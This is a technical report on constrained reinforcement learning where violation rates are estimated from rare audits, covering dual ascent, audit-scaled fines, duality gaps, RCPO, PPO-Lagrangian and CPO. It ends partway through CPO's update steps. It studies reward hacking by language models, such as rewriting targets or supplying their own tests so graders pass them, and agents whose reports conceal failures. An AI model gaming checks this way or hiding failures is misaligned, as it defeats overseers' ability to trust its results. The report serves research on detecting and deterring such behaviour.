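# Lagrangian constrained reinforcement learning when violations are measured by rare audits

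## Constrained reinforcement learning and audited violations

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping some unwanted behaviour below a set limit. For example, a robot may have to move fast without wearing out its joints, or a language model may have to solve programming problems without tampering with the tests that grade it. The most common version penalises the unwanted behaviour, raising the penalty weight when the behaviour is too frequent and lowering it when the behaviour is rarer than the limit. This requires measuring how often the behaviour occurs. Often the only reliable way to do so is an expensive check of a small number of attempts, and the penalty weight then depends on the results of those few checks.

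Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward, a number that scores what the learner did. The policy, π, is the learner's rule for choosing actions or text. It is usually a neural network, and training changes its parameters θ. An episode is one complete attempt by the policy, such as a robot run or a model's response to a prompt. Because episodes involve chance, training tries to maximize the expected reward J_R(π), the average reward over all the episodes the policy might produce.

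Policy gradient methods raise J_R by adjusting θ directly. In a simple form, the learner collects a batch of episodes, compares the reward r_i of each one with the batch average r̄, and moves θ in the direction

g = Σ_i (r_i − r̄) ∇_θ log π_θ(episode i).

The term ∇_θ log π_θ(episode i) is the direction in parameter space that makes episode i more probable. Episodes with above-average reward become more likely, and the others become less likely. The method needs no model of the environment, only one number per episode. Constrained methods use the fact that if training replaces r_i with another number, the policy will move towards episodes where that number is high.

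### The constrained problem

The usual formal setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. Both Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credit the constrained version to Altman's work of the late 1990s. A constrained Markov decision process has a second signal, the cost, which takes the same form as the reward: one number for each step. Summing the costs over an episode (usually with a discount factor γ that gives later steps less weight) and averaging over episodes gives the expected cost J_C(π). The problem is then to

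maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit.

When forbidden behaviour either happens in an episode or does not, a simpler cost is enough. An episode costs 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. J_C is then the violation rate p, the probability that an episode of the current policy contains a violation, and the constraint is p ≤ d. With d = 0.01, one episode in a hundred may contain a violation on average. Because the constraint only bounds a rate, it does not rule out any particular violation. The cost is also the same for mild and severe violations.

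Applications also differ in when the constraint must hold. Stooke and colleagues point out that in safe reinforcement learning the policy should ideally satisfy the constraint throughout training as well as at the end. A robot, for example, can damage itself while learning. A language model that games a test inside a sandbox does less harm during training, so its developer may care mostly about the final policy.

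### The Lagrangian and the multiplier

The standard way to solve the constrained problem is to fold the constraint into the objective. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a work on safe learning with several agents, gives the usual form of this combined objective, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The policy maximises L, and λ minimises it. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy stays below the limit, the bracket is negative, so the minimising λ is 0 and L equals J_R. The policy with the highest worst-case L is therefore the one with the highest J_R among those that respect the limit. Some works put the maximum over policies outside, and others put the minimum over λ outside. In a constrained Markov decision process, both orders give the same value, provided that policies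 may randomise and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit.

In practice, training alternates between the policy and λ, as in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes a step of gradient ascent on the policy followed by a step of gradient descent on λ. For a fixed λ the term λd is a constant, so maximising L is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with the modified reward r − λc, where c is the cost, as *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) explains. The multiplier therefore sets how much reward a violation must bring in before it increases L.

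The multiplier step follows from the derivative of L with respect to λ, which is −(J_C − d). Going downhill means adding a multiple of J_C − d, with a floor at zero. Nobody knows J_C exactly, so the measured violation rate p̂ takes its place:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(p̂ − d)).

This is the dual ascent rule, with step size η. The step is a descent on the Lagrangian above, but *CSPO* (2026) starts from minimising −J_R, which flips the sign of the whole Lagrangian and makes the same update an ascent.

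*CSPO* describes the multiplier as accumulating constraint violation over the iterations. Unless an update has been clipped at zero, λ equals its starting value plus η times the sum of every past excess p̂ − d. A multiplier of 10 can therefore stay at 10 when the policy is exactly at the limit and there is no current excess. The main alternative is a fixed penalty, whose weight the developer sets once and never changes. *SafeDiSTL* treats the pair of updates as an idealised template, because practical algorithms use sampled estimates and may change the optimiser or the schedule.

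### Why only some episodes have a known cost

In the textbook problem, the agent observes the cost at every step, just as it observes the reward. Many violations produce no such signal. For example, language models that learn to program often train on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests, decides the reward. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two ways in which models cheat such checks. In an arithmetic task, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it learns to rewrite the target in its own solution file. In a set of LeetCode programming problems, it supplies its own test function, which the grader then runs. Both tricks earn full reward. A stronger check, such as the full test suite or a check of what the answer means, would expose them, but Li and colleagues note that it usually takes too many resources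 to run on every episode. In their own two environments the stronger check takes few resources, and they deliberately limit its use to study the problem.

Auditing an agent that works on a whole software project can take many steps. In *TestJack* (2026), which studies the trustworthiness of coding benchmarks, another agent conducts each audit by repeatedly building the software and running tests. Most of the work is finding and validating a test that exposes the fault. Running that test on another attempt at the same task takes one execution.

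Human review has a similar limit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes agents whose intermediate actions and outputs appear faster than people can meaningfully review them. The agents' own reports may also conceal failures, so a reviewer who reads only the summary has not checked the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve each action in long chains, and lists batch review as one form of oversight. Long answers in medicine or law are also hard to review, since the violation may be one false statement that only a specialist would notice. In debate, where two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, a violation might be a misleading claim that the opponent did not challenge, and someone has to check the claims in the transcript to find it.

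An audit is an expensive and trusted check of whether one episode was a violation. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that, in general, a developer cannot replace audits by studying the training record more closely. They assume an automatic check that accepts every correct response and also some incorrect ones. They then compare a world where every accepted response is correct with one where some accepted responses are wrong. The check gives the same rewards in both worlds, so the training records have the same distribution. An alarm that uses only the record must therefore go off equally often in both, which means its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Even a developer who knows that violations exist cannot tell from the record which responses they are.

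This is a worst-case result over every notion of correctness consistent with the check. A programmer who opens the solution file and sees a rewritten target can rule out most of those notions at once. But reading the file is itself an audit, and it relies on knowledge that is not in the check's result.

### From audit to policy

Stooke and colleagues write constrained learning as a feedback system. The policy's next parameters depend on its current parameters and on λ. The expected cost of the policy is the system's output, and a control rule turns the history of that output, together with the limit d, into the next λ. Audits alter this picture in one place, because the control rule no longer receives the expected cost, only an estimate of it from a sample. One round of training, an update, then goes as follows:

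1. The current policy produces N episodes. Each has a reward, and none yet has a known cost.
2. The developer picks n of them at random and has them audited. The audit rate is q = n/N.
3. The number of violations found, divided by n, is the measured violation rate p̂.
4. The dual ascent rule moves λ up if p̂ exceeds d and down if p̂ falls short of it.
5. The policy gradient step uses reward minus λ times cost. For unaudited episodes the cost is missing, and training must either leave it out or guess it.

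The next N episodes come from the new policy, which has a new violation rate. Audits affect both the estimate used to update λ and the penalties used to train the policy. An error in step 3 also persists after that update, because λ accumulates past excesses.

### A running example

A small invented example illustrates the loop. All its numbers are calculated from the assumptions stated here.

A policy that violates with probability p earns an expected reward of 2√p. (Honest work could add a constant to this without changing anything below.) The square root means diminishing returns: the policy takes the most profitable opportunities to cheat first, and each further one brings in less. Under multiplier λ the policy maximises 2√p − λp. The derivative is 1/√p − λ, which is zero at

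p = 1/λ².

This holds for λ of at least 1. For smaller λ, the policy violates in every episode. The limit is d = 0.01, and setting 1/λ² = 0.01 gives the multiplier at the constrained optimum, λ* = 10. The reward there is 2√0.01 = 0.2.

Minimizing the Lagrangian over λ gives the same answer. Substituting p = 1/λ² turns it into 1/λ + 0.01λ, which reaches its minimum of 0.2 at λ = 10. This λ* is also the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit d is loosened. Raising d from 0.010 to 0.011 increases the best reward from 0.2000 to about 0.2098, close to the predicted gain of 10 × 0.001 = 0.01.

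Each update has N = 1,000 episodes and n = 50 audits, so q = 0.05.

| Multiplier λ | Violation rate p | Reward 2√p | Expected violations in 1,000 episodes | Expected violations among 50 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0400 | 0.40 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.0156 | 0.25 | 15.6 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 12.5 | 0.0064 | 0.16 | 6.4 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.13 |

Suppose the multiplier λ is 8 and the policy violates the constraint in about 1.56% of episodes, which is above the limit d = 0.01. The auditors check 50 episodes and find one violation, so p̂ = 1/50 = 0.02. With a step size of η = 10, λ rises by 10 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.1 to 8.1, and the violation rate drops to about 1.52%. If the auditors had found no violations, λ would have fallen to 7.9 even though the policy was over the limit, so the noise in p̂ matters a good deal at this sample size.

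The example is easier than real training in one respect, because its policy moves immediately to the best response p = 1/λ². Stooke and colleagues stress that a real policy is only partly optimised at each iteration.

### Notation

Notation varies across work on audits, especially the meaning of p. Throughout, p is the violation rate, q the audit rate, d the limit and λ the multiplier. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) use p for the probability of an audit. They study models that exploit a learned reward model, and they measure "rent", the part of the reward that true quality does not justify. Li and colleagues use p for the share of episodes audited among those that pass the weak check, since an episode that fails it has gained nothing by cheating.

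| Quantity | Symbol | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Moya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | p | h, the hack rate | none; they measure rent | p_H |
| Audit rate | q | p × share passing the weak check | p | ρ × share accepted |
| Fine for a caught violation | fine | a − c, the pass reward minus the corrected reward | F × rent above a tolerance | none; they correct the gradient |

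Several letters also have a second meaning. Moya and colleagues use q for the share of accepted responses that are violations, p for the acceptance rate, and J_C for correctness, which training should raise. Their λ is the fixed strength of a correction, and Li and colleagues' λ is a ratio of penalties, so neither is a multiplier that adapts to a limit. Wang and colleagues use c for the expected fine (p times F in their notation) and ρ for rent.

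The audit rate q is a fraction of all episodes, so if 60% pass the weak check and the developer audits a third of those, q = 0.2. If audits cover only accepted episodes, the fraction of audited episodes with violations is too high to use as p̂ and must be multiplied by the acceptance rate. For example, if half of all episodes are accepted and 2% of those contain violations, p is 0.01, the limit in the running example.

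## Fixed penalties compared with constraints

A developer training with a fixed penalty has to decide how much reward one violation should cancel, while a developer training with a constraint has to decide what rate of violations is tolerable. The rate is usually easier to state. A hospital may have a view on how often a model can give unsafe advice, but hardly anyone can say how many points of a learned reward one piece of unsafe advice should cancel, because such a reward has no natural unit.

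In an example from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019), an agent crosses a grid to a goal over one of two bridges, and the shorter route uses the unsafe one. The agent earns 10 for arriving and loses 1 for every step before that. The designer wants it to stay off the unsafe bridge with 99% probability, so the limit is d = 0.01. The penalty needed to keep the agent off that bridge depends on the map. Suppose the safe route is six steps longer (an invented number, with discounting ignored). The agent always takes the unsafe bridge if the penalty is below 6 and never does if it is above 6. If the designer moves the safe bridge, this threshold changes, while the 1% limit still means the same thing. Paternain and colleagues argue that tuning such weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem, since no simple relation links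 a weight to the behaviour it produces.

A fixed penalty is still better when the developer knows the exchange rate between reward and violations. If the reward is profit in dollars and each violation breaks a $50 part, the penalty should be 50, and the robot should break another part whenever doing so earns more than $50. A limit would hold the violation rate down even when more violations would be profitable. Developers have no comparable dollar figure for violations such as tampering with tests or giving dangerous advice.

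### The multiplier as a price

The exchange rate that reproduces a given limit is λ*. Let P(d) be the highest reward that any policy can earn with a violation rate of at most d. At λ*, and under the conditions for a zero duality gap described below, no policy scores higher on the Lagrangian than P(d):

J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d) ≤ P(d) for every policy π.

Now take the best policy under some other limit d′. Its reward is P(d′) and its violation rate is at most d′, so

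P(d′) ≤ P(d) + λ*(d′ − d).

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ* that touches the curve P at the current limit d, and the curve never rises above it. Where the curve is smooth, the line is its tangent, so λ* = P′(d), the marginal reward from relaxing the limit. Paternain and colleagues use the same curve in their proof, but this report adds the interpretation of its slope as a marginal reward.

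In the running example, P(d) = 2√d has slope 1/√d, which at d = 0.01 gives the λ* of 10 already found. Over 1,000 episodes, permitting one more violation therefore raises total reward by about 10. This slope is accurate only for small changes in the limit. If the limit doubles to 0.02, a linear estimate gives a reward of 0.30 per episode, but the true figure is 0.283. λ* also rises as the limit gets tighter, reaching about 32 at d = 0.001.

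A developer who wants a particular violation rate from a fixed penalty has to know in advance how the violation rate changes with the penalty weight. Measuring this relationship takes a separate training run for each weight.

### What a wrong weight costs

Suppose the running example uses a fixed weight w instead of a multiplier. At w = 5, half the correct value, violations are four times the limit. At w = 20, twice the correct value, the agent earns half the reward the limit allows. These figures depend on the smooth reward curve 2√p. In the bridge example, a small error in the weight can move the agent from never using the unsafe bridge to always using it.

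A correct weight can also become outdated. Suppose the policy learns a new way to violate the constraint that doubles the reward from violations to 4√p. Maximising 4√p − wp gives p = 4/w², so the weight that matches the 1% limit is now 20.

| Training rule | Violation rate before the gain doubles | Violation rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 5 | 4% | 16% |
| Fixed weight of 10 | 1% | 4% |
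| Fixed weight of 20 | 0.25% | 1% |
| Limit of 1%, once the multiplier has settled | 1% (λ = 10) | 1% (λ = 20) |

The gain from cheating can also shrink. A model that cheats on a programming problem gains nothing if it would have solved the problem honestly. If its honest success rate rises from 20% to 60%, the average gain from cheating falls from 80% to 40% of the reward for passing. Halving the gain in the running example makes the reward √p and the correct weight 5. A weight fixed at 10 would then hold violations to 0.25% and give up half the reward available at the limit.

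Dual ascent gradually finds the new weight even if nobody notices that the gain has changed. With λ at 10 and violations at 4%, the next update adds 10 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 0.3 to λ on average. A developer who corrects a fixed weight by hand after reading the audit results is running a slower version of the same loop.

### The fine for an audited violation

So far every violation has carried the penalty. With rare audits, most violations go unpunished, and the fine for the ones that auditors find has to make up for this. Suppose the developer audits each episode with probability q, whatever happened in it, and deducts a fine f for each violation found. A violating episode then loses qf on average. For this to equal λ, the fine must be

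f = λ/q.

With λ = 10 and q = 0.05, the fine is 10/0.05 = 200. A policy exactly at the limit violates the constraint in 1% of episodes, so the 50 audits per update find half a violation on average. The expected fines are therefore 100 per update, or 0.1 for each of the 1,000 episodes, which equals the average from a penalty of 10 on every violation.

If the developer forgets to divide by q and sets the fine to 10, the effective weight is 0.5. This is below 1, so the policy in the running example violates in every episode. If the developer instead halves the number of audits and leaves the fine at 200, the effective weight drops to 5 and violations rise to 4%.

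An adaptive multiplier eventually corrects such mistakes. If training never divided by q, λ would settle at 200 instead of 10. But the formula matches only the average penalty, so a learner fined 200 for one in twenty violations gets a much noisier signal than one fined 10 for every violation.

### Zero duality gap

The earlier argument holds only if no policy has a Lagrangian value above P(d) at λ*. For any λ ≥ 0, the highest Lagrangian value over all policies is at least P(d), because the penalty term doesn't lower the value of a policy within the limit. The dual value is the lowest of these maxima over all λ ≥ 0. The duality gap is the dual value minus P(d), and if it is positive, the earlier argument fails.

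Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if the reward and cost signals are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). They allow a policy to use any probability distribution over actions in each state. The result isn't obvious, because J_R and J_C are generally neither convex nor concave in the policy.

The proof instead uses how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, and any mixture of two achievable sets of frequencies is also achievable. So if one policy is best for a tight limit and another for a loose one, some third policy has the average of their expected rewards and the average of their expected costs. Tossing a coin before each episode to choose between the two has the same effect. The curve P is therefore concave,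 which together with Slater's condition makes the duality gap zero.

In the bridge example, an agent that randomly takes the unsafe bridge in 1% of episodes earns 0.06 more on average than one that never takes it, and its average return equals the dual value. An agent that must make the same choice every time can only take the safe bridge, so its return falls 0.06 short of the dual value. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) extends the theorem to deterministic policies, but only under a non-atomicity assumption, which roughly means that no single state ever has positive probability.

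A neural network can't represent every policy, so Paternain and colleagues also bound the gap for networks. Suppose that for any policy the network can match its action probabilities in every state with a total error of at most ε. The dual value then falls short of P(d) by at most

(B_R + λ_ε B_C) ε/(1 − γ),

where B_R and B_C are the largest possible reward and cost of one step, and λ_ε is the best multiplier for a limit tightened by B_C ε/(1 − γ). This bound is weak when violations must be rare. With B_C = 1 and γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.0001 already tightens a limit of 0.01 to zero. For any larger ε no policy meets the tightened limit, λ_ε is infinite, and the bound is empty. Paternain and colleagues add that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, and so fall short of the flexibility that the theorem requires.

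### Policies during training

A zero duality gap describes values at the optimum, but training passes through many policies on the way there, and the developer eventually has to deploy one of them.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove guarantees for the sequence of policies that dual ascent produces. In each period their agent follows a policy that maximises the Lagrangian for the current multiplier. The measured cost may be noisy as long as it is right on average, which random audits satisfy. The long-run average cost is then within the limit with probability one, and the long-run average reward is within a fixed distance of the optimum that is proportional to the step size η.

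The cost part holds because λ accumulates past excesses. Over K updates, the average measured excess is at most (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK). If λ stays bounded, this bound shrinks to zero as K grows, whether each update uses 1,000 audits or one.

But the average does not show how many extra violations occur while the multiplier approaches λ*. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 10, the multiplier reaches 10 only after the excesses sum to 1, which at 1,000 episodes per update means 1,000 violations more than the limit permits. In the running example, nearly all of them occur in the first update, when the policy violates in every episode. Using a fixed weight of 10 or starting the multiplier near 10 would have avoided them.

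The guarantee also doesn't cover any single policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show this with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step solves the problem. Under the Lagrangian, the agent earns 1 for each step at the base and λ₁ or λ₂ for each step in a region. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in the corresponding region forever. If both equal 1, which is the optimum, every policy earns the same, so the multipliers don't determine which one to choose.

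In a simulation of ordinary training, which alternates gradient steps on the policy with multiplier updates, the agent switches between staying in a region and leaving it. The agent's behavior averaged over time meets the requirement, but the individual policies do not. One multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy did not respond until about round 390,000. A developer who stopped training at an arbitrary round would have kept a policy that fails the task.

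A mixture of all past policies would meet the limit, but it requires storing them all, and averaging the parameters of neural networks does not average their behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the policy the multiplier as an extra input and keep updating the multiplier after deployment. When rare audits measure the violations, the audits therefore have to continue after deployment too.

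Ties like these are common because an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic solution, while a constrained one often needs a randomised solution. The running example has no such ties because its diminishing returns leave only one best violation rate for each λ. Language-model training usually penalises drift from a reference model, which breaks exact ties in a similar way.

### Penalties that apply only above the limit

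A fixed weight doesn't have to be accurate if the penalty stops at the limit. A rectified penalty does this by maximising

J_R(π) − w max(J_C(π) − d, 0).

A policy within the limit incurs no penalty. For a policy above it, the argument about λ* gives J_R(π) ≤ P(d) + λ*(J_C(π) − d), so its penalised score is at most P(d) − (w − λ*)(J_C(π) − d). If w is larger than λ*, this bound is less than P(d), which the best policy within the limit achieves. The penalised problem then has the same optimum as the constrained one, and mathematicians call the penalty exact.

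In the running example, a rectified weight of 30 gives 1% violations and a reward of 0.2, while an ordinary fixed weight of 30 gives 0.11% violations and a reward of only 0.067. If the gain from violations doubles, λ* rises to 20, which is still below 30, so violations stay at 1% under the rectified weight. The developer therefore needs only an upper bound on λ*, which is a much weaker requirement than knowing its value. I think this is the best argument for fixed weights.

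The developer still has to know whether J_C is above d, which a small audit sample can't show. With 50 audits and a limit of 1%, the measured rate is either zero or at least 2%, so a single violation turns the penalty on. If the audits find no violations, the penalty is off, but it would have had no effect because no audited episode has a cost to learn from. A rectified weight of 30 therefore trains the policy just as a fixed weight of 30 would. This happens whenever the number of audits times the limit is below 1.

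Using a separate batch of 50 audits for the switch helps only partly. The penalty then applies in a fraction 1 − (1 − p)^50 of updates, and the result again depends on the weight: the violation rate in the running example settles near 0.88% for a weight of 30 and 0.52% for a weight of 60. Pooling audits from many updates makes the switch more accurate, but most of those audits come from older policies.

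### Certifiable Safe RLHF

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) trains language models using a rectified penalty with a fixed weight. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences, and the earlier Safe RLHF adds a learned cost and an adaptive multiplier. Pandit and colleagues object that a multiplier guarantees safety only on average over training, and that averaging a large model's parameters does not produce the corresponding policy. This agrees with the results of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. Pandit and colleagues also object that the right multiplier differs between prompts, but they acknowledge that their own constraint is an average over prompts, so this objection applies to their method too.

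They prove that if the weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the reward, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much as the constrained optimum. The excess is at most ε because a policy that exceeded the limit by more would lose more than R_max in penalties and score below zero, while the constrained optimum scores at least zero if rewards are never negative. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the same argument needs a weight of 2R_max/ε.

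The theorem needs no estimate of λ*, but the weight it requires becomes very large when violations must be rare. In the running example, the expected reward is at most 2, so the theorem gives a weight of 2,000 for keeping violations below 1.1% (ε = 0.001), although any weight above 10 would be enough. At an audit rate of 5%, the fine would be 40,000. In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate weight by experiment instead of using the theorem's.

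In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their model had a win rate of 59% against Safe RLHF for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counting as half a win. Since they had changed both the cost model and the penalty, they also tested each change separately, with people judging the responses:

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
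| Safe RLHF | Fixed, rectified | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed, rectified | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty added 6 percentage points of safe responses with the old cost model and 18 with the new one. This is evidence for the fixed penalty, but it comes from a single comparison of trained models, and another training run might have given different gaps. Another test compared a weight that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed weight of 30. The fixed weight made all responses safe by the cost model's score but much less helpful, while the varying weight left many responses to adversarial prompts unsafe. Because the fixed weight was also at least three times as large, the test can't separate the effect of fixing the weight from that of raising it.

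The cost model scored every response in these experiments, so audits were not rare, and neither were violations. On a test set of 1,000 labelled responses, a version of the new cost model missed 8 of 534 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 22 of 466 safe ones. If only 1% of responses were unsafe, the same error rates would produce about 57 flags per 1,000 responses, of which only about 10 would be correct. A limit on the flagged rate would then mostly restrict harmless responses.

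### A fixed weight in black-box optimisation

*Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (Om, Sim and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed and adaptive weights outside reinforcement learning, in black-box optimisation. There, an algorithm searches for the best input to a function, and in this paper it can learn about both the function and the constraints only by evaluating inputs. The method ranks candidates by the predicted objective minus λ times the predicted violations. The adaptive version raises λ when few candidates in the latest batch meet the constraints and lowers it otherwise.

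Om and colleagues ran the fixed-weight and adaptive-weight versions four times each on a 200-dimensional test function with two constraints and on a path-planning problem with 15 obstacles. The fixed weight matched or beat the adaptive one, and its final result on path planning was notably better. They attribute this to noisy estimates of feasibility in the early rounds, which disturb an adaptive weight but not a fixed one. They did not vary the noise to test this explanation.

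If the explanation is right, it applies more strongly to rare violations. When 40% of candidates are feasible, estimating that share from a random sample of 50 gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, or a sixth of the share. When the violation rate is 1%, estimating it from 50 audits gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the rate.

Om and colleagues found that performance depended little on the exact penalty weight as long as it was above zero, but this result is harder to transfer to a limit on a policy's violation rate. They were looking for a single good input, and their penalty grew with the size of each candidate's violation and was zero for candidates that met the constraints. A large enough weight on such a penalty rules out candidates that violate the constraints without affecting the others. A limit on a violation rate permits some violations,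 so a fixed weight has to produce the right number of them. The functions in their tasks also stayed the same throughout the search, whereas the reward for cheating can change as a policy learns.

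## How the main algorithms set the multiplier

An adaptive multiplier needs a rule that turns measured costs into a penalty weight, λ. The common rules differ in how much cost information they need and how long a past measurement affects λ. Dual ascent adds up the excesses of many updates, Constrained Policy Optimization computes a new multiplier from each batch, and Safe RLHF applies dual ascent to the scores of a learned cost model. All three were designed for training with a cost for every episode, so rare audits cause a different problem for each.

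### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Many policy gradient methods train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts how much reward it will still collect from a given state. Training reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. This signal is less noisy than comparing whole episodes with the batch average.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, add a multiplier to this pair. Their algorithm, RCPO, works as follows:

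1. The policy acts, and every step returns a reward r and a cost c.
2. The critic learns to predict the discounted sum of r − λc.
3. The actor shifts towards actions that score better than the critic predicted.
4. At the end of an episode, λ moves by its step size times the episode's cost minus the limit. A projection keeps it between 0 and a maximum, λ_max.

Steps 2 and 3 can use a different cost from step 4. A critic that learns from one time step to the next works only for discounted sums, but many constraints have another form, such as a limit on a robot's average torque. Tessler and colleagues therefore train the actor and critic on a discounted version of the cost and update λ from the actual constraint. λ then rises as long as the policy exceeds the real limit, even if the discounted cost approximates the constraint poorly. They prove that training converges to a policy within the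 limit if every local minimum of the discounted cost lies within the limit and λ changes much more slowly than the policy.

RCPO needs a cost for every step to train the policy, but only one total cost per episode to update the multiplier λ. An audit that reports whether an episode contained a violation is therefore enough to update λ. But the critic has no training target for unaudited episodes, because it predicts reward and cost as a single number.

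Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots, with a limit of 25% on average torque to spare the motors. They compared it with fixed weights, including these two:

| Robot | No penalty: torque, reward | Fixed weight 0.1: torque, reward | RCPO: torque, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
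| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

A penalty weight of 0.1 eliminated all of the half-cheetah's reward but reduced the ant's by less than a quarter. RCPO adapted the weight to each robot and finished near the limit on five of them, although three of those ended slightly above it. RCPO clearly failed on the walker, which met the limit with no penalty and earned more than five times as much reward that way as it did under RCPO.

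Dual ascent corrects errors in the multiplier slowly. Suppose that in the running example chance raises λ from 10 to 10.1. The violation rate then falls by about 0.0002, so the next update lowers λ by 10 × 0.0002 = 0.002 on average, which is 2% of the error. After about 50 updates, two thirds of the error is gone. The value of λ therefore depends mostly on the last 50 or so updates, or about 2,500 audits. This averages out much of the noise in a single batch, but λ also takes about 50 updates to respond to a real change.

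### PPO-Lagrangian

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy gradient method that limits how far one update can change the probability of each action. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of safety labels for language models, uses the name PPO-Lagrangian for PPO with an adaptive multiplier on cost.

The usual version trains separate critics for reward and cost. Each yields an advantage, the amount by which an action does better or worse than the policy's average in that state. Training combines the reward advantage A_R and the cost advantage A_C into

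A = (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).

With separate reward and cost critics, a change in λ takes effect immediately. RCPO's single critic predicts r − λc, so it has to learn new predictions whenever λ changes. Separate critics also suit partial audits better, because the reward critic can learn from all 1,000 episodes even if the cost critic has only 50.

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost sum to 1, which keeps the update from growing with the multiplier. At λ = 0 the update uses reward alone, and at λ = 10 the weights are 0.09 on reward and 0.91 on cost. The division does not change which policy is best for a given λ, because it scales the whole objective by one positive number. However, any term left undivided, such as a penalty on drift from a reference model, gains relative weight as λ rises.

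The scale of λ also matters more under this rule. If training does not divide audited costs by the audit rate, λ ends up at 200, and the weight on reward drops from 1/11 to 1/201. With plain gradient steps, the policy learns its task about 18 times more slowly. An optimiser that normalises the size of the gradient undoes part of this slowdown.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Dual ascent reacts slowly because each update starts from the old λ. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, which computes the multiplier from scratch at every update. CPO looks for the best policy that meets the limit and lies within a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most δ. The KL divergence grows as two policies' action probabilities move apart.

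An exact search would take too much computation, so CPO works with approximations that hold for small steps. A batch of episodes supplies the reward gradient g, the cost gradient b, the excess e = J_C − d, and a matrix H that describes how the divergence grows as the parameters change. For a parameter change Δ, CPO solves

maximise gᵀΔ subject to e + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

Reward and cost are now straight-line functions of Δ. The problem may have thousands of unknowns, one for each parameter, but its dual has only two: the multiplier λ on cost and a second multiplier μ on the size of the step. (Achiam and colleagues write ν and λ for these.) The best step is

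Δ = H⁻¹(g − λb)/μ.

It follows reward minus λ times cost, just as a dual ascent learner does. With A = gᵀH⁻¹g, B = gᵀH⁻¹b and S = bᵀH⁻¹b, the multipliers when both constraints restrict the step are

λ = (B + μe)/S and μ = √((A − B²/S)/(2δ − e²/S)).

For a policy exactly at the limit, e is zero and λ = B/S. Moving the parameters in the direction H⁻¹b changes reward at rate B and cost at rate S, so λ is again the reward gained per extra unit of cost, this time measured from one batch. In the running example, this ratio at the limit is the slope of the reward curve, so CPO finds λ* = 10 without any information from earlier updates.

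A complete update has five steps:

1. The policy produces a batch, from which CPO estimates g, b, e and H.
2. CPO checks whether any step inside the trust region can meet the limit. None can if e is larger than √(2δS).
3. If such a step exists, CPO solves the dual problem for λ and μ and proposes the step Δ.
4. If none exists, CPO proposes a recovery step, Δ = −√(2δ/S) H⁻¹b, which lowers cost as fast as the trust region permits and ignores reward.
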